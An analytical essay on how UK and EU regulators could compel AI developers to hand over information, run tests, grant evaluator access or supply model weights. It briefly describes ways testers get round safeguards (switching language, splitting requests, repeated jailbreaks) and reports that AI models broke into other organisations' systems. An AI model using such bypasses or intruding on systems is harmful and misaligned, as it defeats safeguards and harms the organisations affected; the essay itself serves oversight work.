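- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal thresholds.
- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that counts as a merger.
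- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to a higher level of control.

To answer such questions, the CMA needs contracts, board papers and details of who supplies the computing power. It has little reason to ask what a model can do, except to establish whether two companies compete.

In June 2026 the CMA used the digital markets regime to impose requirements on Google's AI search features. Google must let news publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews and out of the training and fine-tuning of its models, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. Checking that Google complies is a digital markets function, so the CMA could use section 69 to ask which publishers' articles went into a particular model's training data. The section does not limit such requests to models already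 on sale.

In November the CMA dealt with an AI product before its launch, this time under consumer law. Meta told the CMA that it planned to bring Muse, a personal AI agent, to the UK. The CMA (2026) reported that over the following weeks the two discussed customers' statutory rights and Meta made its terms fairer. Muse launched on 24 November while discussions continued. The CMA did not mention a formal notice in its account. Meta had a good reason to cooperate anyway, since the CMA could enforce consumer law against it from the first day of sales.

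### Could the CMA demand dangerous-capability results?

Suppose AISI hears that an unreleased model did alarmingly well in its developer's tests of whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer refuses to share the results, and AISI asks the CMA to demand them.

The CMA would first need a purpose of its own. It can use section 26 only if it suspects an anti-competitive agreement or an abuse of dominance, and section 109 only if there is a possible merger. Section 174 is more promising because a market study can examine whether something about the supply of a product harms consumers' interests, which is broad enough to include some safety problems. In a study of AI assistants, the CMA could reasonably ask developers what they know about the risks to their users. But a biological weapon threatens everyone, not only the product's users, and nobody in the UK can yet buy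 this model. A public body may use a power only for the purposes for which Parliament gave it. If the CMA's real aim was to obtain the results for AISI, the developer could ask a court to quash the notice, and opening a market study as cover would strengthen the developer's case.

The CMA has its best chance of using section 69 successfully if the developer is Google. Conduct rules for designated firms may aim to ensure that users have the information they need to understand a service and decide how to use it. If Google planned to put a new model into AI Mode, the CMA could ask how often the model gives false answers. It would struggle to explain how a biological weapons test would help it regulate search. If the developer were not designated, the CMA would also have to show how the test results relate to its regulation of another firm.

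Relevance is easier to show once the purpose is sound. Sections 26 and 69 refer to what the CMA "considers" relevant, so a court would normally ask whether the CMA's view was rational rather than substitute its own. The CMA might obtain some dangerous-capability results in an ordinary competition case. If two developers that both sell AI tools for finding security flaws wanted to merge, their models' hacking scores would help to show how closely they compete. But the CMA would get those scores because the two businesses overlap, and it could not get them for a more dangerous model whose developer had no merger planned.

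The CMA would also have difficulty passing the results to AISI. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act restricts what the CMA can do with information about a business that it obtains through its functions. It can disclose the information with consent, for criminal investigations, or to help another body carry out certain statutory functions, but AISI has no statutory functions. The CMA could consult AISI's staff as technical advisers on a competition case, but they could use the results only for the CMA's purposes. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their work, so GCHQ might lawfully see the results, but AISI is not an intelligence service.

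Even where disclosure is lawful, section 244 of the Enterprise Act requires the CMA to consider the public interest, the harm to the business and how much it needs to disclose. The published version of the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) omits material for these reasons.

The CMA would therefore lack a proper purpose for making the demand of almost any developer. Even if it had one, AISI could not use the results for its own assessments without the developer's consent. Asking an existing regulator to act for AISI is not a substitute for legislation.

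### What an AI statute could copy

The power to make a firm generate information is the most useful part of section 69 for AI. Regulators can already use section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act to obtain facts that a firm has never written down, but section 69 expressly covers information that the firm must produce. A public body with the same power could tell a developer to sort 10,000 test transcripts by the reason each attempt failed, even if the developer had never planned to do so. It could also require records of future events, such as every occasion in the next three months when a model used inside the company exceeds its permissions. The cost could be high, so an AI statute should, unlike the text of section 69, require the public body to show that the work is proportionate.

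Preservation matters because a developer can delete test logs long before anyone asks for them. Section 80 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* makes it unlawful, without a reasonable excuse, to destroy, falsify or conceal relevant information in several situations, including when a firm knows that the CMA is investigating it for a first designation. Microsoft has had this duty since May 2026, and the CMA did not have to list the documents it covers. An AI statute could impose a similar duty from the point when a developer begins testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The CMA's powers do not extend to confidential legal advice, and an AI statute would need the same exception, but it should make clear that a developer cannot protect ordinary test results by sending them to its lawyers.

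The CMA can also extend its own deadline in a designation case if someone's failure to answer a notice prevents it from doing its job. The extension lasts until the information arrives. This works for the CMA because a firm gains no new freedom during the extension. An AI developer that could release its model in the meantime would benefit from the delay, so an AI statute would have to block the release as well as extend the deadline.

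Section 69 is a poorer guide to what a notice should say. The two older Acts require the CMA to state why it wants the material, which lets the recipient check the demand against the purpose. An AI statute could combine that rule with the wider powers of section 69, as in this illustration, which does not come from any bill or proposal:

1. The public body may by notice require any person to provide, generate or keep information that it reasonably considers necessary to assess whether a frontier model poses a serious risk to public safety or national security.
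2. The notice must identify the model, the risk and the function for which the public body needs the information.
3. The public body may share the information with another public authority only to help either of them assess or reduce that risk.

The first paragraph supplies the purpose that the CMA lacks, and the third avoids the obstacle in Part 9. If Parliament gave the power to a regulator and left the testing to AISI, it would also have to name AISI as a permitted recipient of the results, or the regulator might be unable to share them.

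## Powers to require a live test or demonstration

A regulator can use a document power to learn what a firm already knows or could work out. With a test power, it can choose the conditions and see how the firm's system behaves under them. Suppose a developer's records show that its model refused 98% of requests for help writing malicious software, but every request was in English and came in a single message. A regulator might want to know what happens when the user writes in Russian or spreads the request over ten harmless-looking messages. If nobody at the company has tried this, somebody has to run a test to find out.

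Ofcom (the UK communications regulator) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can already require a firm to run a test, with the firm's own staff operating the system. The European Commission can go further and conduct its own tests of an AI model.

### Section 100 of the Online Safety Act

Ofcom enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. Under section 100, Ofcom can issue a notice demanding any information it needs to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to carry them out. The demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information.

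The recipient may have to "obtain or generate" information that it doesn't have. Ofcom treats a test as one way of generating information, although the section does not expressly empower it to order one. In a footnote to its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom infers this power from a later subsection, which refers to "a test or demonstration of a kind required by a notice". The inference is reasonable, but an AI statute should state the power outright, because a developer with a release date at stake would have good reason to challenge an inferred power.

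Under that later subsection, Ofcom can require a firm to let an authorised person remotely watch its systems, features and algorithms working in real time, or the results of a test as they appear. The firm must get at least seven days' notice. Ofcom expects screen sharing on a video call will usually be enough, and expects to reserve this power for more serious or complex cases. It would normally send the firm a draft notice first and discuss the technical arrangements.

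Ofcom can send an ordinary section 100 notice, including one that requires a test, to anyone who appears able to generate the information. It can require remote viewing only from companies that run regulated services, support them or control access to them, as app stores do. A developer whose model powers another company's search engine might count as supporting a regulated service. Ofcom could order a developer with no such connection to perform a relevant test, but could not require the developer to let it view the test remotely.

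According to the guidance, Ofcom sets the parameters of a test in the notice and usually decides what the test data should contain. It can also supply the data. To check how well a service detects a certain kind of illegal image, for example, Ofcom could send a password-protected set of images, and the service would run them through its software and report how many it detected. The service would use a separate test server if it had one, to avoid disturbing its users. Ofcom expects to receive most results as totals, averages or percentages. It does not expect to require open-ended or continuous tests, though it may ask for a repeat after a firm has fixed a problem.

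The firm's employees operate the service throughout the test. Ofcom's staff can watch and talk to them, but cannot operate the service or change any part of it. Most of the guidance describes Ofcom's intentions, and Ofcom can depart from it if it explains why. The restriction on Ofcom's staff is firmer because it follows from the Act, which only lets Ofcom "view" the information.

Ofcom can also watch a test at a firm's UK premises, after giving seven days' notice of an inspection or 28 days' notice of an audit. Remote viewing is more useful for American companies because they don't need premises in the UK.

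### Tests in competition and data protection law

Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* is more explicit, allowing the CMA to require firms to "perform a specified demonstration or test" and to "vary their usual conduct" towards some or all of their users or potential users. When the CMA consulted on how it would use these powers, Amazon called them "unprecedented".

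The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* gives field trials of an algorithm as an example of a test. The CMA might also have a firm vary how it presents choices to users, to see what difference this makes. Before ordering such a test, the CMA considers how valuable the evidence would be, whether the firm could reliably carry out the test, and what it would cost both sides. It also expects to discuss a draft notice with the firm.

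The power to vary conduct could be particularly useful for AI. Developers often put filters around a model to block dangerous requests and answers. A public body with a similar power could require a developer to turn off these filters for a few test accounts, to find out what the model can do without them. The words "potential users" would also be useful because an unreleased model has no customers yet.

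The CMA has less power to watch a test, because section 71 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets its staff in only after a firm has failed to comply. It would normally receive a written account of the first attempt. The CMA also cannot use section 71 to access premises, equipment or individuals outside the UK, although the power covers information and services abroad.

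A skilled person may be able to do more than the CMA's own staff. Under section 79, a firm must give the skilled person access to the services, equipment and people they reasonably need to prepare the report. If the CMA appointed a testing company to examine one of Google's AI search features, the company could argue that it needed to run its own tests, and the CMA could make Google pay the company's fees. This is probably the closest existing UK power to independent testing, but the report would have to concern digital markets, and it is not clear that an unreleased model counts as a "service".

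Data protection law lets the regulator inspect an organisation but does not expressly let it order a test. Under section 146 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the Information Commission (until September 2026 the Information Commissioner) can send an organisation an assessment notice to check whether it is complying with data protection law. Its staff can enter premises, examine equipment, ask for explanations and observe the processing of personal data there. They could, for example, watch a developer's staff filter personal data out of a training set, but section 146 does not let them supply their own prompts and demand the model's answers.

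Since February 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a report from an approved expert at the organisation's expense. This helps with technical questions, but an appeal can delay both the report and the inspection. The organisation normally does not have to comply until the appeal period ends or, if it appeals, until the appeal is decided. That would be too slow for an AI model due for release in three weeks. In urgent cases the Commission can override this delay and require action after seven days. It can act faster still if it reasonably suspects certain breaches or an offence.

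### The EU's power to evaluate AI models

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from AI developers. The Commission can fine a company that fails to answer or gives incomplete or misleading information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model directly on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The AI Office can check whether a company is complying with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate "systemic risks" from the most powerful models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

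The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It must tell the company the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards before requesting access. The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

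These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). More detailed rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Those rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), address several practical problems that Ofcom's guidance leaves open. The Commission can ask for any access appropriate to the evaluation, including more than the company's own employees have. It can set minimum standards for the model's speed and for how many requests the model handles at once. The company must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging of what the testers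 do. When choosing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object if it thinks the expert fails to meet the legal criteria.

It is less clear whether the Commission can test a model before release. Stan reports that it can, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could argue that a model still in testing falls outside the Act. The Commission could reply that a finished release candidate is no longer a prototype, and that the implementing rules let it take urgent measures to prevent a model from being made available on the market, which suggests it need not always wait for release.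 For an early checkpoint, the developer has the better argument.

The Commission started with requests for information. It sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

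In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If it does, and the companies' answers also prove insufficient, the AI Office would have its first ground for an evaluation under Article 92. By early December, there had apparently been no public report of the Commission requesting access to a model.

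| Power | Who operates the system | Who chooses the test | Minimum notice | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 100, Online Safety Act | The firm's staff | Ofcom | Seven days for remote viewing | Section 100 does not say |
| Section 69, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | The firm's staff | The CMA | None in section 69 | Section 69 does not say, but the CMA can charge the firm for a skilled person |
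| Section 146, Data Protection Act | The firm's staff | No express test power | The appeal period, or seven days or less in urgent cases | The firm, for an approved person's report |
| Article 92, EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | The Commission or its experts | None; the Commission sets the deadline | Neither the article nor the implementing rules say |

### Testing a frontier model under these powers

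Ofcom's approach works best when the tester can prepare the whole test in advance, such as running a system on a list of 5,000 images to measure its detection rate. With the same power, AISI could write 5,000 prompts for a developer's staff to run. The results would be useful for some purposes, such as comparing how often two models refuse dangerous requests.

Testers often decide what to ask next after reading the model's last answer. A tester looking for a way around a model's safeguards might try a direct request, then a fictional setting, then a combination of two approaches that each partly worked. If every round needed a fresh notice with seven days' warning, ten rounds would take ten weeks. A public body could try to avoid this by describing the tests broadly. The CMA can "specify" a test by naming its category, so it might require a firm to run any test of a certain type that its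 officers choose over the next two weeks. The firm could object that this was a demand for open-ended access, and the CMA would have to show that the requirement was proportionate.

"Viewing" a test also does not give AISI's staff a right to run their own tests for several weeks. They could ask a developer's engineer to type in each prompt during a video call, but this would be impractical for tests with thousands of runs, and the engineer would see every prompt.

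The remote viewing power in section 100 is also limited to systems and features "used by a service" and information that a service generates during a test. Ofcom could watch a test of the model behind a search engine's current AI answers, but probably not a test of its unreleased replacement, which is not yet in use. Ofcom might be able to order that test under its general power to require a company to generate information, but it would probably have to rely on the developer's account of the result.

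Test questions should stay confidential because a developer that knows them can train a model to answer them well, or to refuse those particular requests, without making it safer in general. This can happen by accident if logs of the test end up in training data. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves or reveal what the government knows about a threat. Ofcom's passwords protect the test data on its way to the firm, but the firm's staff need to open it to run the test. Even if AISI's staff ran the test through an API, the questions would reach computers that the developer or its host controls.

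The EU lets the Commission have the logs switched off. Developers can reasonably object, because they use logs to detect stolen accounts and attempts to copy the model. A test account with weak safeguards and no logs would be attractive to an intruder. The developer could instead keep encrypted logs that the two sides can open only together, after a suspected security incident. The developer could still make a second copy, so the most sensitive questions might need a separate computer system.

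Computing capacity is expensive, and a developer may have little to spare just before a release. Suppose AISI wants a model to attempt 500 hacking tasks 20 times each, and each attempt takes an hour. The 10,000 attempts would take about six weeks if the developer allowed ten at a time, but just over two days if it allowed 200. A developer could therefore comply with a notice for API access and still make the test impossible to finish. The Commission's power to set minimum standards for speed and capacity addresses this problem.

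At $15 a run, the same test would cost $150,000. The case for charging the developer is that it created the risk and that UK regulators already make firms pay for expert reports. But if testing is free to the public body, its staff have little reason to avoid wasteful tests, so a notice should limit how much computing can be used.

### New wording for an AI statute

The main change from the existing UK powers would be to let the public body carry out the test. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill or proposal:

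1. The public body may by notice require a developer to allow persons authorised by the public body to test a frontier model, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use the model.
2. Authorised persons may choose the inputs, operate the model and change the tests in response to the results, at any time during the period stated in the notice.
3. The developer must provide the computing capacity stated in the notice, and must bear the cost up to the limit stated there.
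4. The developer must not use the inputs or outputs to train or alter any model. It may examine a record of them only with the public body's consent or in order to deal with a security incident.
5. The public body may instead require the developer to perform a specified test and to let authorised persons watch it in person or remotely.

Paragraph 1 avoids both the doubt about whether an unreleased model is "used by a service" and the exclusion in the EU's definition. Paragraph 2 replaces the right to view with a right to operate the model, and makes clear that the public body doesn't need a new notice each time its testers think of a new test.

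Paragraph 5 keeps the Ofcom approach as an option. It would often be the better choice for a quick check, or for a test that needs equipment only the developer has. It also gives fewer outsiders access to a valuable model. A developer could reasonably ask the public body to explain, before demanding independent access, why a supervised test would not be enough.

Paragraph 4 is the hardest to get right. If testers find a way to make a model give instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer needs enough detail to fix the problem before release. But if the developer receives every prompt, it may block only those prompts, and the testers will have to write new ones to check the fix. The public body could describe the weakness, give the developer a few examples and keep the rest for a second test.

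## Whether model weights count as information or documents

If a statute lets a regulator demand "information" or "documents", it is unclear whether the regulator can demand a copy of a model's weights. A developer's test results are clearly information and a safety case is clearly a document, but weights are harder to classify. They are a file of learned numbers, much like other data a firm holds, yet with the software to run them they are also the developer's main product.

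No UK court seems to have decided whether model weights count as information or documents, and the question could arise under existing law. Suppose a bank trains a model to decide who gets a loan, and the FCA suspects the model treats some customers unfairly. The FCA can use section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act to get the bank's test results. If it also asked for the model's weights, so that its own staff could run it, the bank might reply that section 165 doesn't cover the weights.

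Whether weights count as information or documents matters more for frontier models. If Parliament copied the usual wording into an AI statute, it might give a public body the right to a copy of every frontier model without debating the idea. Or a developer might dispute the wording in court as the release date approached.

### The statutory definitions

Under *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 417* (2000), "documents" includes "information recorded in any form". If the information isn't legible, producing it includes producing a legible copy. Since 2003, producing it has also included producing a copy from which someone can "readily" get a legible version, so a firm can send a spreadsheet as a file instead of printing it.

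*Competition Act 1998, Section 59* (1998) has the same basic definition of a document, and the CMA can again require a legible copy. "Information" includes estimates and forecasts. If the CMA can require information, it can also require any document it believes may contain it.

The CMA's powers over mergers and markets, in sections 109 and 174 of the Enterprise Act, go slightly further on legibility, because producing a document includes producing a "legible and intelligible" copy of information recorded in some other form.

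The two newest powers, section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, refer to "information" and aren't limited to existing records. The 2024 Act also defines "digital content" as "data which is produced and supplied in digital form" (Better Regulation, 2024). This would fit the weights of a downloadable model, but section 69 doesn't use the term, and a developer could argue that Parliament left it out deliberately.

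The rules on legibility produce odd results for weights. A model with a trillion weights, printed as digits at 5,000 numbers a page, would fill 200 million legible pages that would mean nothing to a reader. The rules do not state that information must be readable before it counts as a document. They provide only that production "includes" making a legible copy, although a developer could argue that Parliament was plainly thinking of material that people can read.

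### Electronic files as documents

The courts have long accepted that a document need not be on paper. In *Grant v Southwestern and County Properties* (1975), the High Court held that a tape recording was a document for the purposes of a lawsuit. In *Derby v Weldon (No 9)* (1991), it held the same of a company's computer database, so far as the database contained information that could be retrieved and made readable. The civil procedure rules in England and Wales now define a document as "anything in which information of any description is recorded". These rules also limit the CMA, which cannot use sections 109 and 174 to demand documents that a civil court could not.

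The tape is a helpful comparison for a regulator because it is a document even though nobody can read it without a machine. Weights are also recorded data that the firm holds and can copy. None of the definitions depends on why a firm keeps the information or how much it is worth, so a regulator can demand a customer list even if it is the company's most valuable asset.

A tape plays back a conversation that took place and a database returns what somebody entered, but a model can write a computer program that nobody had written before. The developer could therefore argue that the weights are a capability rather than a record, and that demanding them is more like demanding a machine than a file.

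Ordinary software falls somewhere between the two. Courts have ordered companies to disclose source code (the instructions that programmers write), usually to a few named experts under strict confidentiality terms. Source code is also part of a working product, so something can be both a product and a document. However, an expert can read source code to find out what a program does, and can learn far less by reading a model's weights.

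### What the courts have said about neural networks

Two recent cases deal with the legal nature of neural networks, the type of program that includes today's frontier models, but neither is about a regulator's powers.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case the High Court decided in November 2025, the picture agency Getty accused Stability of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. During the trial Getty withdrew a key part of its case, admitting that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). It still argued that Stability had infringed its copyright by importing and distributing the finished model. This claim required the model to be both an "article" and an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs.

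The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty on the first point. She held that an electronic copy with no physical form can be an article, because authors would otherwise lose protection when people deal in copies electronically (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, she applied the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that courts can apply its words to technology that didn't exist when Parliament passed it. An earlier case, *Sony v Ball* (2004), had considered whether stored information could make a memory chip an infringing copy, but not whether the information itself could be an article.

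Getty lost on the second point. The judge found that the weights did not store any of the photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Stability had copied photographs during training, but that made no difference (see the extracts in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

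A regulator could use the first ruling to argue that older words such as "document" can cover weights. The second ruling is of limited help to the developer, because a file of learned patterns is still recorded information, even though the judge found that the weights were not a record of Getty's photographs. The finding would matter more if the CMA wanted to know what was in a model's training data. Under the Competition Act, it could demand the weights as a document that it believed might contain that information, and the developer would cite *Getty* to argue that they don't contain it. The CMA might reply that the finding was about Stable Diffusion, and that other models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. It could also avoid the argument by using section 26 to demand the weights as a document relevant to its investigation.

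*Getty* would not settle a dispute over an information notice, because the judge was interpreting copyright law. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that she relied partly on related provisions that expressly mention electronic storage. Her decision also doesn't bind other High Court judges. She gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

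The second case, *Emotional Perception AI*, was about a company's attempt to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other files that produce a similar emotional response. Patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so the courts had to decide whether a neural network is a program. The High Court thought a trained network applies its own weights without relying on instructions. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the weights and similar learned values are a set of instructions, according to CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top*.

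In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court also held that a neural network is a program. According to the court's official summary, *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the network is a set of instructions for manipulating data, and it isn't hardware because the same network can run on many types of machine. The company still won its appeal, because its system also needed a physical computer and so was more than a program "as such". The network is a program even if its weights are fixed and a manufacturer has built them into a circuit. IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are “programs for computers”* (2026) notes that it also doesn't matter that a computer produced the instructions.

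This weakens the comparison with a machine from the factory. If a network is a set of instructions, a file that stores it looks much like a file of source code. But the Supreme Court was interpreting the European Patent Convention and wanted to follow the European Patent Office where it could, neither of which concerns regulators' powers. The court also described the network as a whole. The weights are only part of the program, and a regulator that received them without the software and details of the network's structure might be unable to run the model.

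### Reading intrusive powers narrowly

The developer's best argument is that Parliament must use clear words to authorise a serious intrusion. The idea goes back at least to *Entick v Carrington* (1765), in which the King's messengers had searched a writer's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant. The court ruled that this was trespass because no law authorised it.

Modern courts read broad wording in statutes the same way. In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), a tax inspector demanded documents that included a bank's legal advice. The statute let inspectors demand documents relevant to a tax bill and didn't mention legal advice. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that these general words did not override the right to keep such advice confidential. In a 2021 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the High Court held that the government could not use a power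 to authorise interference with "specified" property to authorise hacking of a broad, loosely described class of devices.

A developer would have some difficulty relying on these cases. The courts treat the confidentiality of legal advice as a fundamental right but give trade secrets much less protection. Information notices exist largely to obtain material that firms would prefer to keep private. The developer also keeps its model when a regulator takes a copy, and English courts have been slow to treat information as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company could not hold on to a customer's database as security for an unpaid bill, because nobody can physically possess a database.

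A court might doubt that Parliament had anything like model weights in mind when it wrote "information recorded in any form" in 2000. If weights leaked from a regulator, the developer could lose much of what it spent on training, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards. Firms also face penalties for ignoring a notice, and courts are reluctant to interpret words broadly when the result is punishment.

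A court would probably accept that a file of weights is recorded information, and therefore a document under the Financial Services and Markets Act and the Competition Act. The regulator would find it harder to show that it reasonably needed a copy. The FCA might well succeed with the bank's loan model, which is of little use to anyone else and cheap to keep safe. Justifying a copy of a frontier model would be much harder if the FCA could run the same tests on the developer's computers. Neither side could be sure of the result in advance.

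### Copying, inspecting and using the weights

The classification matters a great deal if the public body wants its own copy of the weights. If weights are documents, a notice to produce them also gives a financial regulator the right to copy them under section 175 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which has no special rules for a file this sensitive.

A public body could instead inspect the weights at the developer's premises. Its staff would use the developer's machines, perhaps to measure what happens inside the model as it answers a question, and would leave without a copy. Civil courts separate inspection from copying, since one side in a lawsuit can look at a document before asking for a copy. In *Derby v Weldon*, the judge recognised that the court might need to control how the other side inspected the database. But a power to demand documents is a poor basis for weeks of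 technical work on site, and the developer could fairly say that inspecting a file does not include running experiments on it.

The question of whether weights count as information or documents hardly arises with remote use, because the weights stay where they are. The model's outputs are information on any definition, and a regulator that can make a firm generate information or perform a test can already ask for them. Parliament could therefore exclude weights from the information power and still let AISI's staff test models through an API.

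### Naming weights in the statute

An AI statute should say whether the public body can demand weights, so that nobody has to argue about the word "document". The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill or proposal:

1. "Weights" means the numbers that a model has learned in training, however anyone stores them, and includes any part of them and any changes made by further training.
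2. A power in this Act to require information or documents does not include a power to require a copy of weights.
3. The public body may require a copy of weights only by a separate notice, which must name the model and explain why testing on the developer's computers would not be enough.
4. This section does not affect the meaning of "information" or "document" in any other Act.

Paragraph 1 covers weights that a manufacturer has built into a chip. It also covers the small add-on files in which developers often store the results of fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour considerably.

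Paragraph 2 excludes only copies of the weights, so the public body could still ask how many weights a model has, where the developer keeps copies and who has had access to them. A broader exclusion, such as "information relating to weights", would be a mistake, because almost everything a developer knows about its model relates to the weights in some way.

Parliament could leave out paragraph 3 if it never wanted the public body to hold a model. This would make the statute easier to pass, and developers would have less reason to fear a notice. But the body could not then require a copy for the few tests that need one, for example because the questions are too secret to send to a developer's computers. If Parliament kept the paragraph, it should also require the developer to supply the software and any decryption keys, since a developer could otherwise comply by sending an encrypted file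 that nobody else can open.

Paragraph 4 protects existing regulators. Without it, the bank in the earlier example could argue that Parliament names weights when it wants a regulator to have them, so the older Acts, which never mention weights, don't cover them.

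## Forms of access a notice could demand, from API to weights

Testers can run most tests of a frontier model without a copy of its weights. They can learn a good deal through an API, and more if the developer switches off the safeguards, lets them train the model further or shows them what happens inside it. Each of these steps also exposes the developer to more risk and expense, so a public body should normally demand the least intrusive access that lets it answer its question.

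Researchers differ on how much access an audit needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) used the same black-box, grey-box and white-box categories as RUSI, and counted access to the weights as white-box. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading models then had mostly black-box access, meaning they could only submit inputs and see outputs. Casper and colleagues compared this to judging software without reading or changing its source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because it shows testers how the system would behave in practice. Both papers can be right, because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

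*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these categories into three levels. At Level 1, evaluators get black-box access and basic information about the model, which might be enough for a minor update. Level 2 adds fine-tuning and more detail about the developer's own tests, for a model much more capable than the last one. Level 3 adds access to the model's internal workings and the developer's full test reports, for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide Level 2 now without significant security risks. They designed the levels partly to explain the EU's code of practice, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

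The labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" would cause trouble in a legal demand because researchers define them differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also include a version of the model without its safety training in their black-box level, which ordinary API customers never get. A developer that received a demand for "black-box access" could choose whichever meaning suited it. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) calls instead for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluators are testing, but a developer could also dispute what counts as "sufficient". A notice would be safer if it listed what the testers must be able to do.

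### API access with the safeguards on

The simplest notice would demand API access through an account much like a customer's. AISI's staff could send requests to the unreleased model, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and record what it did. The developer would have to pay for the computing and keep the account secure. This access would reveal little about how the model works, although someone who collected enough of its answers could train an imitation on them.

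This is the right access for testing safeguards because testers face the same obstacles as the public. They need many attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.) If an attacker tried 20 different jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the account after the first few, but a tester who stopped after three refusals would learn very little.

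API access with the safeguards on is a poor way to measure what a model can do. Given the same requests, Astra refuses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that refuses only 59% of them. A tester with an ordinary account might therefore conclude that Sol was more dangerous. But when AISI tested both models' hacking ability without their cyber safeguards, Astra was far ahead.

### API access with the safeguards off

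A developer usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and also puts filters, known as classifiers, around it. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place. To remove those too, the developer has to supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the safety training or has had it reversed. A notice should therefore mention both kinds of safeguard.

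With access to a version without safeguards, testers can find out whether a model fails at a task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try. This matters even if the public will never get that version, because jailbreaks sometimes work and anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. To estimate how much harm the released product would do, testers also need to know how well its safeguards work. The results depend on the testers' skill too, since a model given poor tools or too little time may fail at something it could otherwise do.

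The extra cost is small if the developer already has a helpful-only version for its own tests. The security risk is greater than with an ordinary account, because a dishonest tester, or anyone else who obtained the login, could use the model for a real attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and records of what each user does.

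### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI used this kind of access for the cyber results it published on 1 December 2026. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations, but it planted none in this one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

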